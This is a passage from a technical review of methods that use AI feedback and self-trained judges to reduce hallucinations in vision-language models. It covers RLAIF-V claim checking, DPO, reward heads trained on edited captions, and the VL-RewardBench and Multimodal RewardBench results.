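The bracket is 1 if claim $c_i$ fails the test and 0 otherwise. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. The researchers keep at most two random pairs per question. Since this score favours short answers, they also drop pairs with a very short chosen answer until the average difference in length is less than one word.

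DPO trains the model on these pairs. The updated model then answers another batch of 4,000 questions, the labeller scores the new answers, and training continues. There are four rounds in all. For the smaller of the two models in the paper, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight GPUs, and training took only six.

### Two answers, nine claims

Suppose a photograph shows a woman slicing bread in a kitchen, with a cat on a chair, one cup on the table and a clock at ten past four. The model's first answer is "A woman in a green apron slices bread at a wooden table. A cat sits on a chair, and the clock shows twenty past two." Its second is "A woman in a green apron slices bread. A dog lies under the table, and two cups stand beside the bread." With invented probabilities, the labeller's replies might be:

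| Answer | Claim | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The apron is green | 0.93 | 0.05 | Accepted |
| First | The woman is slicing bread | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| First | The table is wooden | 0.90 | 0.07 | Accepted |
| First | A cat sits on a chair | 0.88 | 0.10 | Accepted |
| First | The clock shows twenty past two | 0.31 | 0.62 | Rejected |
| Second | The apron is green | 0.93 | 0.05 | Accepted |
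| Second | The woman is slicing bread | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Second | A dog lies under the table | 0.08 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| Second | Two cups stand beside the bread | 0.41 | 0.55 | Rejected |

The first answer scores −1 and the second −2, so the first becomes the chosen answer. If the labeller had miscounted the cups and accepted the claim about their number, both answers would have scored −1 and formed no pair. A single missed error often produces a tie like this, which loses some data but does no harm.

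DPO trains only on which answer won, so it makes the whole first answer more probable, including the wrong time on the clock. Only other samples with the correct time can offset this.

### Do the smaller questions give better labels?

Yu and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the labels. For comparison, the labeller also graded whole answers, using prompts that awarded up to three points for accuracy and up to three for helpfulness. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from claim splitting and 66.7% of those from whole-answer grades.

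The second figure is weaker than it looks because a pair counted as agreement even when the person thought the two answers were equally good. If a third of the pairs were ties, choosing at random would also have given about 66.7%. The sample may also have been small, because every percentage for RLAIF-V's own variants is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be with 30 pairs.

The effect on training is firmer evidence. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each kind of label:

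| Source of the labels | Agreement with people | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| Whole-answer grades | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Claims, checked by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| Claims, checked by OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

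Training on whole-answer grades barely improved the model. The whole-answer prompts also covered helpfulness, so splitting answers into claims was not the only difference, but a gap of over 30 points is hard to explain by the prompts' wider scope. The comparison with VLFeedback is weaker evidence about GPT-4V as a judge, because other models wrote the answers in that dataset.

With the smaller labeller, OmniLMM 12B, the reduction on Object HalBench was only about two thirds as large as with the larger one. Simple questions make the labeller's job easier, but its ability still matters. *When to Rethink* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer models. A judge replied yes or no to each answer from Qwen2.5-VL, and the model then kept the answer or tried again. Stronger judges made the final answers more accurate.

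How rejected claims are added up also matters. Yu and colleagues tried dividing their number by the total number of claims, which seems fairer to long answers. Agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the trained model hallucinated in 27.1% of Object HalBench answers instead of 13.3%. A plausible reason is that a model can lower the share of rejected claims by padding its answer with true ones. Adding six true claims to a four-claim answer with one false claim lowers the share from 25% to 10%, but the reader still sees the same false claim.

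Yu and colleagues tested same-condition sampling using the questions from RLHF-V. After training on pairs of answers sampled under the same conditions, the model hallucinated in 10.1% of its Object HalBench answers. When they replaced the preferred answers with RLHF-V's human-corrected ones, the rate was 25.7%, even though the human-corrected answers were more accurate. They suspect that DPO learned superficial differences between the human-corrected and model-generated text.

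That may be right, but the released RLHF-V data contain no answers from LLaVA-1.5, so the replacements were also less like what the model would write. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of matching style from the benefit of on-policy data. On-policy data also isn't essential, because pairs from OmniLMM's first round reduced hallucination in four other models too, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM.

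### A stronger labeller, or the model itself

The paper uses one name for two quite different settings. In the first, LLaVA-1.5-7B learns from LLaVA-NeXT 34B, an open model almost five times its size. In the second, OmniLMM 12B labels its own answers.

The table gives the results and those of best-of-N selection, which the next part explains. The human evaluation covers 146 answers. RefoMB is the researchers' own benchmark, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's, using a long, human-corrected description of the image. By construction, GPT-4V scores 50%.

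| | 7B before | Trained | Best of 32 | 12B before | Trained | Best of 16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 54.5% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Human evaluation, answers with a hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 39.7% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 29.5% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 63.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
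| RefoMB, wins on accuracy | 36.9% | 47.2% | 55.7% | 44.7% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| RefoMB, wins overall | 16.2% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 30.3% | 50.0% |

After training, LLaVA-1.5 made fewer errors than LLaVA-NeXT, the larger model that labelled its answers, so its improvement did not come simply from copying the labeller. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 12.6% of its own Object HalBench answers and 53.4% of those in the human evaluation.

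The second setting is closer to real self-improvement. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) criticises RLAIF-V for needing other models as labellers, but that objection applies more to LLaVA than to OmniLMM. The only outside help in OmniLMM's loop came from the text model that split the answers, which received no images. The labeller was also a fixed copy of OmniLMM, so its scoring could not become more lenient during training.

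A model can catch errors that it has just made, probably because the question removes the text that led to them. After "a plate of food with", a fork is a likely continuation. The question "Is there a fork?" doesn't mention a plate, so the answer depends more on the image. Sun and colleagues saw such contradictions between yes/no answers and descriptions as a weakness of POPE, but RLAIF-V derives its training signal from them.

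Yu and colleagues emphasize that the self-trained model is more trustworthy than GPT-4V. This holds on Object HalBench, in the human evaluation and for accuracy on RefoMB, but not on MMHal-Bench without best-of-N selection. Although the self-trained model made fewer mistakes, its answers were less useful, and GPT-4 still preferred GPT-4V's answers overall by a wide margin.

Newer systems have since adopted this method. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) reports training a model partly with RLAIF-V and extending the method to video.

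### Choosing among finished answers

The derivation of DPO shows that the trained policy and the reference model together define a reward. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. Yu and colleagues use this reward for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This step requires no labeller or claim splitting.

The ordinary DPO reward adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens, which can favour short answers. Suppose training has made most tokens slightly less probable. An answer of 40 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.03 has a total of −1.2, while one of 80 tokens with an average of −0.02 has a total of −1.6. The short answer wins, although its average token has lost more probability. RLAIF-V therefore divides by the number of tokens, $T$:

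$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})}$$

With the divided reward, the longer answer scores higher. In a test with 64 answers per question from LLaVA-1.5, the undivided reward selected answers 7.7 words shorter than average, while the divided reward selected answers 3.9 words longer than average.

Selecting the best of 16 answers improved the 12-billion-parameter model's results only modestly, given the extra generation required. It lowered the hallucination rate in the human evaluation from 35.6% to 29.5% but made no difference on Object HalBench, perhaps because only 4.5% of answers had an error left to remove. On a larger set of 261 RefoMB questions, accuracy wins rose only from 54.8% to 56.9%, and overall wins fell from 25.9% to 25.2%.

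The 12-billion-parameter model's reward can also improve other models' answers. Yu and colleagues used it to choose among answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, and the answers of both models improved.

### Leaving things out

In the kitchen example, "A woman slices bread" would score 0 and beat both fuller answers. The length filter would probably remove such a pair, but it only counts words, so it wouldn't catch an answer that describes fewer things in the same number of words.

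RLAIF-V training seems to have made the model mention fewer objects. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested the public 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model on 500 COCO photographs. CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, fell from 14.4% to 3.4%, but recall of the objects present also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%. The captions named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2, although they grew slightly longer, from 90 words to 93.

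To see how much of the gain came from saying less, Lee made the original LLaVA-1.5 end its captions earlier, until its recall matched RLAIF-V's. On COCO, this reproduced 61% of the fall in CHAIR-I. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V had lost little coverage, it reproduced only 20%. So the training brought a real improvement, but on COCO it was less than half the reported gain.

Making the trained model write more recovered only 2% of the lost recall, because nearly all the extra mentions repeated objects already in the caption. But the original model's caption of the same photograph named almost half of the missing objects.

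Most later claim-level methods try to reward completeness as well as accuracy, among them *CCCaption* (2026) and *BalCapRL* (2026). Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two goals directly. They split video captions from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model into claims and rewarded precision (the share of claims that the video supports), recall (the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covers) or both. Results on DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a reference, were:

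| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 31.4% | 38.8% |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| Claim precision | 43.1% | 34.6% |
| Claim recall | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| Both | 48.2% | 36.3% |

Rewarding precision alone lowered recall by four points. The combined reward gave the best precision but still lowered recall somewhat on this test. Coverage improved slightly on another benchmark. These rewards are far from self-generated feedback, because a 235-billion-parameter model checked the claims and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the references.

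Human-written references are hard to do without. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro lists the differences between a caption and a reference and checks each one against the image. It found 0.80 missing facts per caption with a human-written reference and 0.44 for the same captions without one. Across captions, its counts also agreed less with GPT-5.2's on missing facts (a correlation of 0.33) than on false claims (0.54). Omissions are harder to judge because the caption contains no statement to check, so the model has to notice what is missing.

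*ClaimDiff-RL* also shows that no setting produced both the fewest false claims and the fewest missing facts. With equal penalties for all errors, the trained model's captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. Heavier penalties for severe errors reduced false claims to 1.32 but raised missing facts to 0.92.

Another remedy is to reward parts of an answer separately, so that one error doesn't count against everything around it. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, give each clause its own reward:

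$$r=\begin{cases}-r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{false}}) & \text{if it names any absent object}\\[2pt] -r_0 & \text{if it names no object}\\[2pt] r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}})+r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_{\text{false}}$, $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{rep}}$ count the absent objects, the present objects mentioned for the first time and the repeated ones. The $\lambda$ functions grow with these counts, and the other symbols are fixed weights. In the second kitchen answer, only the clause about the dog would lose reward for mentioning it. Vague filler also lowers the reward, so it is a poor way to avoid mistakes.

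Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this reward. On COCO photographs, the trained model mentioned 69.6% of the objects present, up from 50.5%, and its hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. The clause-level reward raised a combined score for accuracy and coverage from 64.2 to 78.7. Training on the same annotations with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives the whole answer one reward, lowered the score from 64.2 to 51.4. A larger model produced the annotations, which covered 160 kinds of object in 5,000 images, and people checked samples of them.

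### What the labeller cannot correct

RLAIF-V's splitting prompt excludes opinions and subjective statements, so qualities such as tone, relevance and clarity never become yes/no questions and have no effect on the score. An answer that contains nothing checkable gets the best possible score of 0. This can lead to answers like one the paper shows about the colours in a picture of a room before and after renovation. The self-trained model mentioned neutral tones, "pops of color" and an air of elegance, but missed that there were two pictures, which GPT-4V pointed out.

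Errors that the labeller shares with the model are a deeper problem. If the labeller always accepts a certain false claim, answers with and without that claim get the same score, so the scores don't train the model to drop it. Training also removes true claims that the labeller always rejects.

Xiao and colleagues retested the self-trained model, and their results fit this account. Its free-form answers scored 62.4 on the HaloQuest benchmark, up from 39.9 for the original OmniLMM. But its accuracy on yes/no questions hardly changed on POPE (88.0% to 87.7%) and fell on DASH, another test of whether objects are present (79.0% to 76.3%). The model had apparently learned to write claims that its yes/no answers already supported, but not to answer yes/no questions more accurately.

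How much this matters depends on the claims. For common objects, newer models seem to have few errors that they can't detect. *CLOSE* (2026) has Qwen3-VL-8B check the objects in its own captions without human labels. Blind checks against the images confirmed a hallucinated object in 54 of 500 captions before this step and in none after it at the strictest setting, while the average caption shrank only from 318 words to 309. (CHAIR's official script had counted 440 hallucinations in the original captions, but 80 of these were the word "orange" used as a colour.)

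In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), models write both the questions and the answers they train on. When people checked the labels, 18% of those from a model judge were wrong, as were 24% of those chosen by majority vote among the model's answers. The paper's method instead uses a fixed program to compute each answer from a structured description of the image, and checks every fact the program uses. This lowered the error rate to 6%, but it works only for questions that fit a template.

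*OmniHallu* (2026) instead uses a claim checker, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that can label a claim supported, unsupported or uncertain. Uncertain claims go to a group of specialised models. Verdicts with a probability above 85% skip that step, so the checker's confident mistakes still get through.

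## Training a judge without human labels

A builder can also train a separate judge before training any policy. The judge can then label answer pairs for several policies and, once they are trained, pick the best of N answers. Its accuracy is easy to test on pairs whose better answer is already known, so a builder can catch a bad judge before using it to train a policy.

Training a judge usually requires many labelled pairs, which are scarce. MM-RLHF's reward model was trained on that dataset's human labels, and the 4-billion-parameter judge in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) was trained on 436,000 preference samples. *MSRL* (2026) needs fewer multimodal pairs because it does most of its judge's training on text-only preferences first. Lin and colleagues used no human preference labels, and neither did a second team in October 2026.

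### Two benchmarks for judges

Researchers mostly test such judges on two sets of preference pairs. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs where it picks the answer labelled as better, so guessing gives 50%.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to be a hard test. They pooled pairs from five existing datasets, including POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong, then checked these by hand and removed pairs that were wrongly labelled or differed only in style, which left 932. They added 318 pairs on mathematics and university-level questions, for which GPT-4o drafted the labels and the researchers checked them against known answers. Of the 1,250 pairs, 749 test hallucination, 318 test reasoning and 183 test general requests.

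This selection lowers some scores to far below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used as filters, gets 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, and the 72-billion-parameter version gets only 32.8%. On randomly chosen pairs of the same kinds, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. A small judge can therefore gain many points on VL-RewardBench just by no longer making the mistakes it shares with the four filter models.

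People labelled 2,421 of the 5,211 pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025). Three annotators, hired at $250 an hour, judged each of these pairs, which cover general requests, university-level knowledge and mathematics. For knowledge and mathematics, they checked the reasoning behind answers already known to be correct and rejected about 40% of them as flawed. The other 2,790 pairs cover coding, safety and short questions about images, and their labels come from existing answer keys. One group of safety pairs uses questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the correct answer is always "unclear". The best judges tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72.0% overall.

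### Learning from its own verdicts

Lin and colleagues used one model, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B, to write answers, make worse versions of them and judge the results. Their 100,000 prompts came from LLaVA-OneVision's training data.

For open questions, the model answers twice and then rewrites one of its answers, changing one or two details but keeping the style and length. In the paper's example, a downtown of 40- to 50-storey glass towers becomes a suburb of colonial buildings 10 to 15 storeys high. The unaltered answer counts as the better one. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one becomes the chosen answer, and a different one, picked at random, becomes the rejected answer.

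The model then judges each pair in both orders, giving its reasons before its verdict. Lin and colleagues keep the written judgements only when the model picks the expected answer both times. They fine-tune the model on these judgements, and the improved model judges the pairs again, for four rounds in all.

Checking both orders removes verdicts that depend on which answer came first, but some lucky guesses still pass. A judge guessing at random would pick the right answer in both orders a quarter of the time. Llama passed the check on 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round, so some of the judgements it first learned from were probably right by accident.

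The judge's written reasons did improve. In one example, the two answers disagreed on whether a double-decker bus was blue or red. The first-round judge called both answers accurate and chose the one that said red because it was more detailed. By the third round, the judge gave the wrong colour as its reason for rejecting the answer that said blue. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later reasoning was better in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

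| Accuracy | Before | After four rounds | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: general | 29.7% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 30.4% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% | 70.5% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general | 59.0% | 59.1% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge | 50.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning | 51.7% | 53.1% | 64.9% |
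| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 31.7% | 32.9% | 66.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: short visual questions | 56.5% | 68.9% | 87.2% |

The two largest gains, about 21 points each, raise the judge's score from far below chance to roughly chance. Li, Wei and colleagues selected those pairs to be hard for small models, so much of the gain may come from Llama losing faults it shared with the models used for filtering. The 12-point gain on short visual questions is better evidence of improved judgement because those pairs were not selected this way.

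The safety score hardly changed, which is unsurprising because none of the training pairs contained deliberately biased or toxic answers. The score for general requests was flat overall, but accuracy in spotting the correct answer rose from 54% to 64% on instructions from VisitBench and fell from 58% to 52% on captions of NoCaps photographs. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of images in NoCaps.

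Lin and colleagues also tried building the short-answer pairs from the datasets' correct answers. Majority voting gave better judges, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on the short visual questions. More of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter, but some of the advantage remained when both sets were the same size. They suggest that a correct verdict can rest on bad reasons. In one case the judge chose the right transcription of a number because that answer also described the font, and missed the extra digits in the other answer. But this could also happen with majority-vote pairs. A simpler explanation is that requiring five matching answers selects questions the model handles fairly well, whereas a correct answer may be one lucky guess among 16.

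The whole project took about 400 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent human annotation would cost $500,000 to $1 million, or $5 to $10 per prompt. That seems high if annotators only need to choose between two answers, a task for which Sun and colleagues paid $0.30.

### One changed word

In Lin and colleagues' open-ended pairs, the altered answer began as a separate sample, so the two texts differ in more than the planted error. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead edit a copy of the same text. They start with captions that people wrote for images from the web. In their example, the original caption mentions two brown horses next to a red fence. The edited copy changes only the fence's color, to blue, and the judge has to score the original higher. A simple program swaps the word without using a model, and produces 22,000 pairs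 in ten seconds on one processor core.

The two captions have the same author, style and length, so a judge can't use these to tell them apart. If a model wrote only the rejected caption, the judge could learn to recognize the writer. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a judge this way, to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The judge scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and when choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations than a random choice would.

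Their judge is tiny. Qwen3-VL reads the image $I$, the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, and at each of its layers it produces a vector $h_t$ for every token $t$. The judge takes these vectors from one layer below the top, averages them over the answer and forms a weighted sum:

$$s_w(I,x,y)=w^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Qwen3-VL stays frozen, and training changes only the weights $w$, called a linear head. For the 2-billion-parameter model, $w$ contains 2,048 numbers.

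Training uses the Bradley-Terry rule on small batches of $B=8$ pairs, comparing every original caption with every edited one:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_i^{+}-s_j^{-})\big),\qquad \beta=0.1$$

Here $s_i^{+}$ is the score of the $i$-th original caption and $s_j^{-}$ is the score of the $j$-th edited caption. If the red-fence caption scores 12 and the blue-fence one 7, the term for that pair is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.47$. Only eight of the 64 comparisons in a batch set a caption against its own edited version, and the other 56 use an edited caption of a different image.

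A simplified model shows why the eight matter. Suppose the rejected captions all came from other images. The best possible score would then be, up to a constant for each image,

$$s^{*}(I,y)=\log\frac{p(I,y)}{p(I)\,p(y)}$$

which measures how strongly caption and image go together. If captions on every topic are equally likely to be right about details, their accuracy cancels out of this ratio, and the red and blue fences get the same score. Now suppose that a share $\eta$ of the original captions is correct, and that the edit turns a correct caption into a wrong one and vice versa. The best lead for the correct version is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ (taking $\beta=1$). With 90% of captions correct, that is $\log 9\approx 2.2$, so the judge can learn the right order even though a tenth of its labels are backwards.

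In practice the difference was small. A 2-billion-parameter judge trained only on other images' captions reached 99% accuracy on that task but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, against 58.2% for one trained on edits of the same caption. (Both of these judges were fully fine-tuned models.)

The final training set is messier than the horse example. Half of its pairs have a single substitution, and in another 15% the program changes every colour, number and position word. The rest have sentences dropped and reordered, an ending taken from another caption, or a caption from another image.

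Swapping words at random can also produce odd phrases, which a judge might learn to spot without looking at the image. To test for this, Li, Fan and colleagues made edits that kept the caption true. The 2-billion-parameter head preferred the original 51.2% of the time, close to chance, while Qwen3-VL's own probabilities, with no added training, favoured it 91% of the time. The head was apparently not judging captions by how natural their wording was.

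### Where labels still came in

Li, Fan and colleagues used labelled data to choose the layer. They trained heads on every layer and picked the one with the best accuracy on the general, knowledge, mathematics and coding pairs of Multimodal RewardBench. The chosen layer was four below the top in the smallest Qwen3-VL and twelve below in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last one. Neighbouring layers did about as well, so a much smaller labelled set might have been enough.

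Because of this choice, Li, Fan and colleagues don't count Multimodal RewardBench as evidence that the method transfers to new data, and rely more on VL-RewardBench. The method also benefits from human-written captions and from Qwen3-VL's training, which included distillation from stronger models.

### Strong on hallucination, weak elsewhere

For comparison with a judge trained on labels, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter one called VL-MDR on 321,000 preference pairs labelled by people and by other models. These are the results on VL-RewardBench:

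| | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, answer probabilities only | 52.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Linear head, 2B | 42.5% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 66.9% | 59.2% |
| Linear head, 32B | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| VL-MDR, 7B | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.8% |

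The 32-billion-parameter head beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points over all pairs. Its whole advantage comes from the hallucination pairs, which make up 60% of the benchmark. When the three categories are weighted equally, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points. On general requests, the head does slightly worse than guessing, and the small head does ten points worse than the same model's untrained probabilities. Training a judge to detect changed facts evidently doesn't train it to identify the more helpful answer.

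Even the 81.0% may slightly overstate the head's ability. Some of the hallucination pairs come from POVID, whose rejected answers are correct descriptions with errors inserted, much like the head's training data. The benchmark also consists largely of pairs that small models got wrong when asked for a written verdict. These pairs are easier for a judge that works differently. The untrained 2-billion-parameter model's probabilities score 59.8% on hallucination, whereas Qwen2-VL-72B, giving written verdicts, scores 32.8%.

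VL-MDR is only slightly ahead over all pairs but leads by 24 points on general requests. Part of that lead may come from overlap between training and test data, because four of VL-MDR's seven training sources also supplied pairs to VL-RewardBench. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in their version of the benchmark overlapped with RLAIF-V's training data. Judges fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for judges not trained on them, but did no better on the rest.

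Li, Fan and colleagues also compared the edited captions with RLAIF-V's pairs, using 15,000 of each. A head on the frozen 2-billion-parameter model scored 3 to 4 points higher when trained on the edits, measured on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that they used to pick layers. But when they trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs, it reached 61.3% on those categories, compared with 57% to 58% for heads trained on the edits. The RLAIF-V labels do contain useful information, but a linear head can't extract much of it. The head's main advantage is that training it takes about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning, not counting the passes through Qwen3-VL that both need.

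Asking Qwen3-VL-32B for a written verdict is still more accurate than using the head. On MMRB2, a newer benchmark that also covers generated images, the written verdicts scored 64.6% and the head scored 59.9%.

### A preference for length

On the "unclear" questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter head scored 99.8%, the 8-billion-parameter head 18.7% and the 32-billion-parameter head 74.2%. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute these differences to answer length. Across eight training runs at each size, the 2-billion-parameter head's scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of −0.57), while the 8-billion-parameter head's rose (0.44). The correct answer is always the same word, so a slight preference for short or long answers can lead a head to get nearly all of these pairs right or nearly all of them wrong.

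Swapping one word to control for length works within a pair, but most comparisons in a batch are between captions of different images, which have different lengths. The pairs with missing sentences or foreign endings add to the problem. The loss does not force the judge to ignore length, and the same recipe produced opposite preferences in two sizes of the same model.

Including safety and short visual questions reverses the ranking of the two heads on Multimodal RewardBench. Over all the released pairs, the 2-billion-parameter head scores 70.8% and the 8-billion-parameter head 65.9%. On the other five categories, the larger head leads by 65.8% to 60.2%, so anyone choosing by the overall score would pick the worse judge for those tasks.

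### Two judges with the same score

Li, Fan and colleagues then trained two heads on different subsets of the edited captions. The first was trained on the edits that most reduced CLIP's score for how well caption and image match, and the second on edits that the score did not reflect. The two heads scored almost the same on the five categories, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the first head scored higher (78.4% against 72.0%), while the second did better on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

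CLIP often misses an edit because it reads only the first 77 tokens, while the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs the edit comes after that point, and the edits CLIP missed are from this group. The split is therefore largely between edits near the start of a caption and later ones. The position of the errors in a caption changed what the judge was good at.

Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the choice of training pairs determines the reward, and that the benchmark score doesn't reveal this choice. That is fair for a single overall score, but another benchmark's category scores clearly showed the difference between these two heads, so more detailed reporting would have revealed it.

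### Choosing among the policy's own answers

In a more practical test, best-of-N selection, Li, Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B write 16 captions for each photograph in two sets of COCO prompts, and had a judge choose one. The heads trained on edited captions did not help pick the most truthful caption. They ranked a caption above a copy with one planted mistake at least 93% of the time, but the difference in score was often smaller than the ordinary variation in score among the 16 captions, each of which had its own small errors.

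They therefore trained a new head on the policy's own answers. They used the CHAIR procedure to identify captions that mentioned objects not in the image, and known answers to identify correct responses to questions about mathematics and university subjects. This gave 3,462 pairs, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The table averages the results over the four combinations of prompt set and captioning model.

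| How the caption was chosen | CHAIR-S (lower is better) | The judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single most-probable-token caption | 37.1 | – |
| At random from 16 | 39.1 | – |
| By the 8B head trained on edited captions | 39.7 | 68.2% |
| By the 2B head trained on the policy's own answers | 32.1 | 61.5% |
| Best possible choice | 7.7 | – |

The new head lowered CHAIR-S by 5.1 points compared with the model's ordinary captions (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), although it was clearly the worse judge on VL-RewardBench. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained the head without any pairs from the second prompt set, which has a different kind of prompt, CHAIR-S on that set still fell by 4.1 points.

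CHAIR supplied some of the training labels as well as the final score, so the head may have learned to favour captions that mention fewer objects. Li, Fan and colleagues don't measure how many of the objects in each image the chosen captions mention. The labels also depend on people, who annotated the objects in COCO and wrote the answer keys. These annotations and answer keys are not preference labels, but they exist only for certain images and questions.

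### When random pairs do almost as well

Li, Fan and colleagues tested whether a better judge produces a better policy by training Qwen3-VL-2B with DPO on three sets of its own answers. For the first set, the 8-billion-parameter head trained on edited captions picked the best and worst of the 16 candidates. The second used the 3,462 verified pairs. For the third, they paired two candidates at random and labeled one of them better.

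| Training pairs | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Picked by the head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| Verified | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
| Random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

Random labels reduced hallucination, as measured by CHAIR-S, as much as verified ones did. Li, Fan and colleagues say that DPO on self-generated pairs mildly reduces hallucination whatever the labels, and that they have not yet shown that the judge affects the policy. Accuracy on the two question sets, MathVista and MMMU, changed by less than two points in every case.

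Random labels are unlikely to teach a model to hallucinate less, because pairs that push the policy towards one kind of answer should on average be offset by pairs that push it away. The 3.4-point fall with random labels is only 17 of 500 captions and could be chance. CHAIR-I hardly changed with random pairs but fell by one point with verified pairs, so the labels may have had some effect. Training on the head's pairs gave the lowest CHAIR-S, but it also shortened the captions by 7%, which leaves less room for errors.

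The training was also very light. DPO's loss started at 0.69 and ended between 0.64 and 0.68, and the length limit excluded about a fifth to a quarter of the pairs. RLAIF-V's results suggest that labels matter more when training goes further. In that work, training on whole-answer grades barely changed LLaVA-1.5, while training on claim-by-claim labels cut its hallucination rate by more than half. Still, the random pairs show that CHAIR-S can easily drop a few points without any useful feedback.

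Chen and colleagues also found little connection between a judge's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on its labels. They used seven judges in turn to build preference pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The judges' average accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 44.0% to 71.8%, but the trained models all scored between 100.3 and 101.9 on LLaVA-Bench, up from 90.3, and between 3.9 and 4.2 on MMHal-Bench, up from 3.2. The model trained with the least accurate judge did do worse on a harder version of LLaVA-Bench, scoring 71.6 while the others scored 75.0 to 77.9. Without a random-pair control, it's impossible to tell how much of the shared improvement came from the labels.

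### What a benchmark score is worth to a builder

Li, Wei and colleagues report a much better result for their benchmark, VL-RewardBench. They had six judges choose among eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions, and the judges' accuracy on the benchmark correlated at above 0.9 with the improvement from best-of-N selection. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 35.7% to 52.5%.

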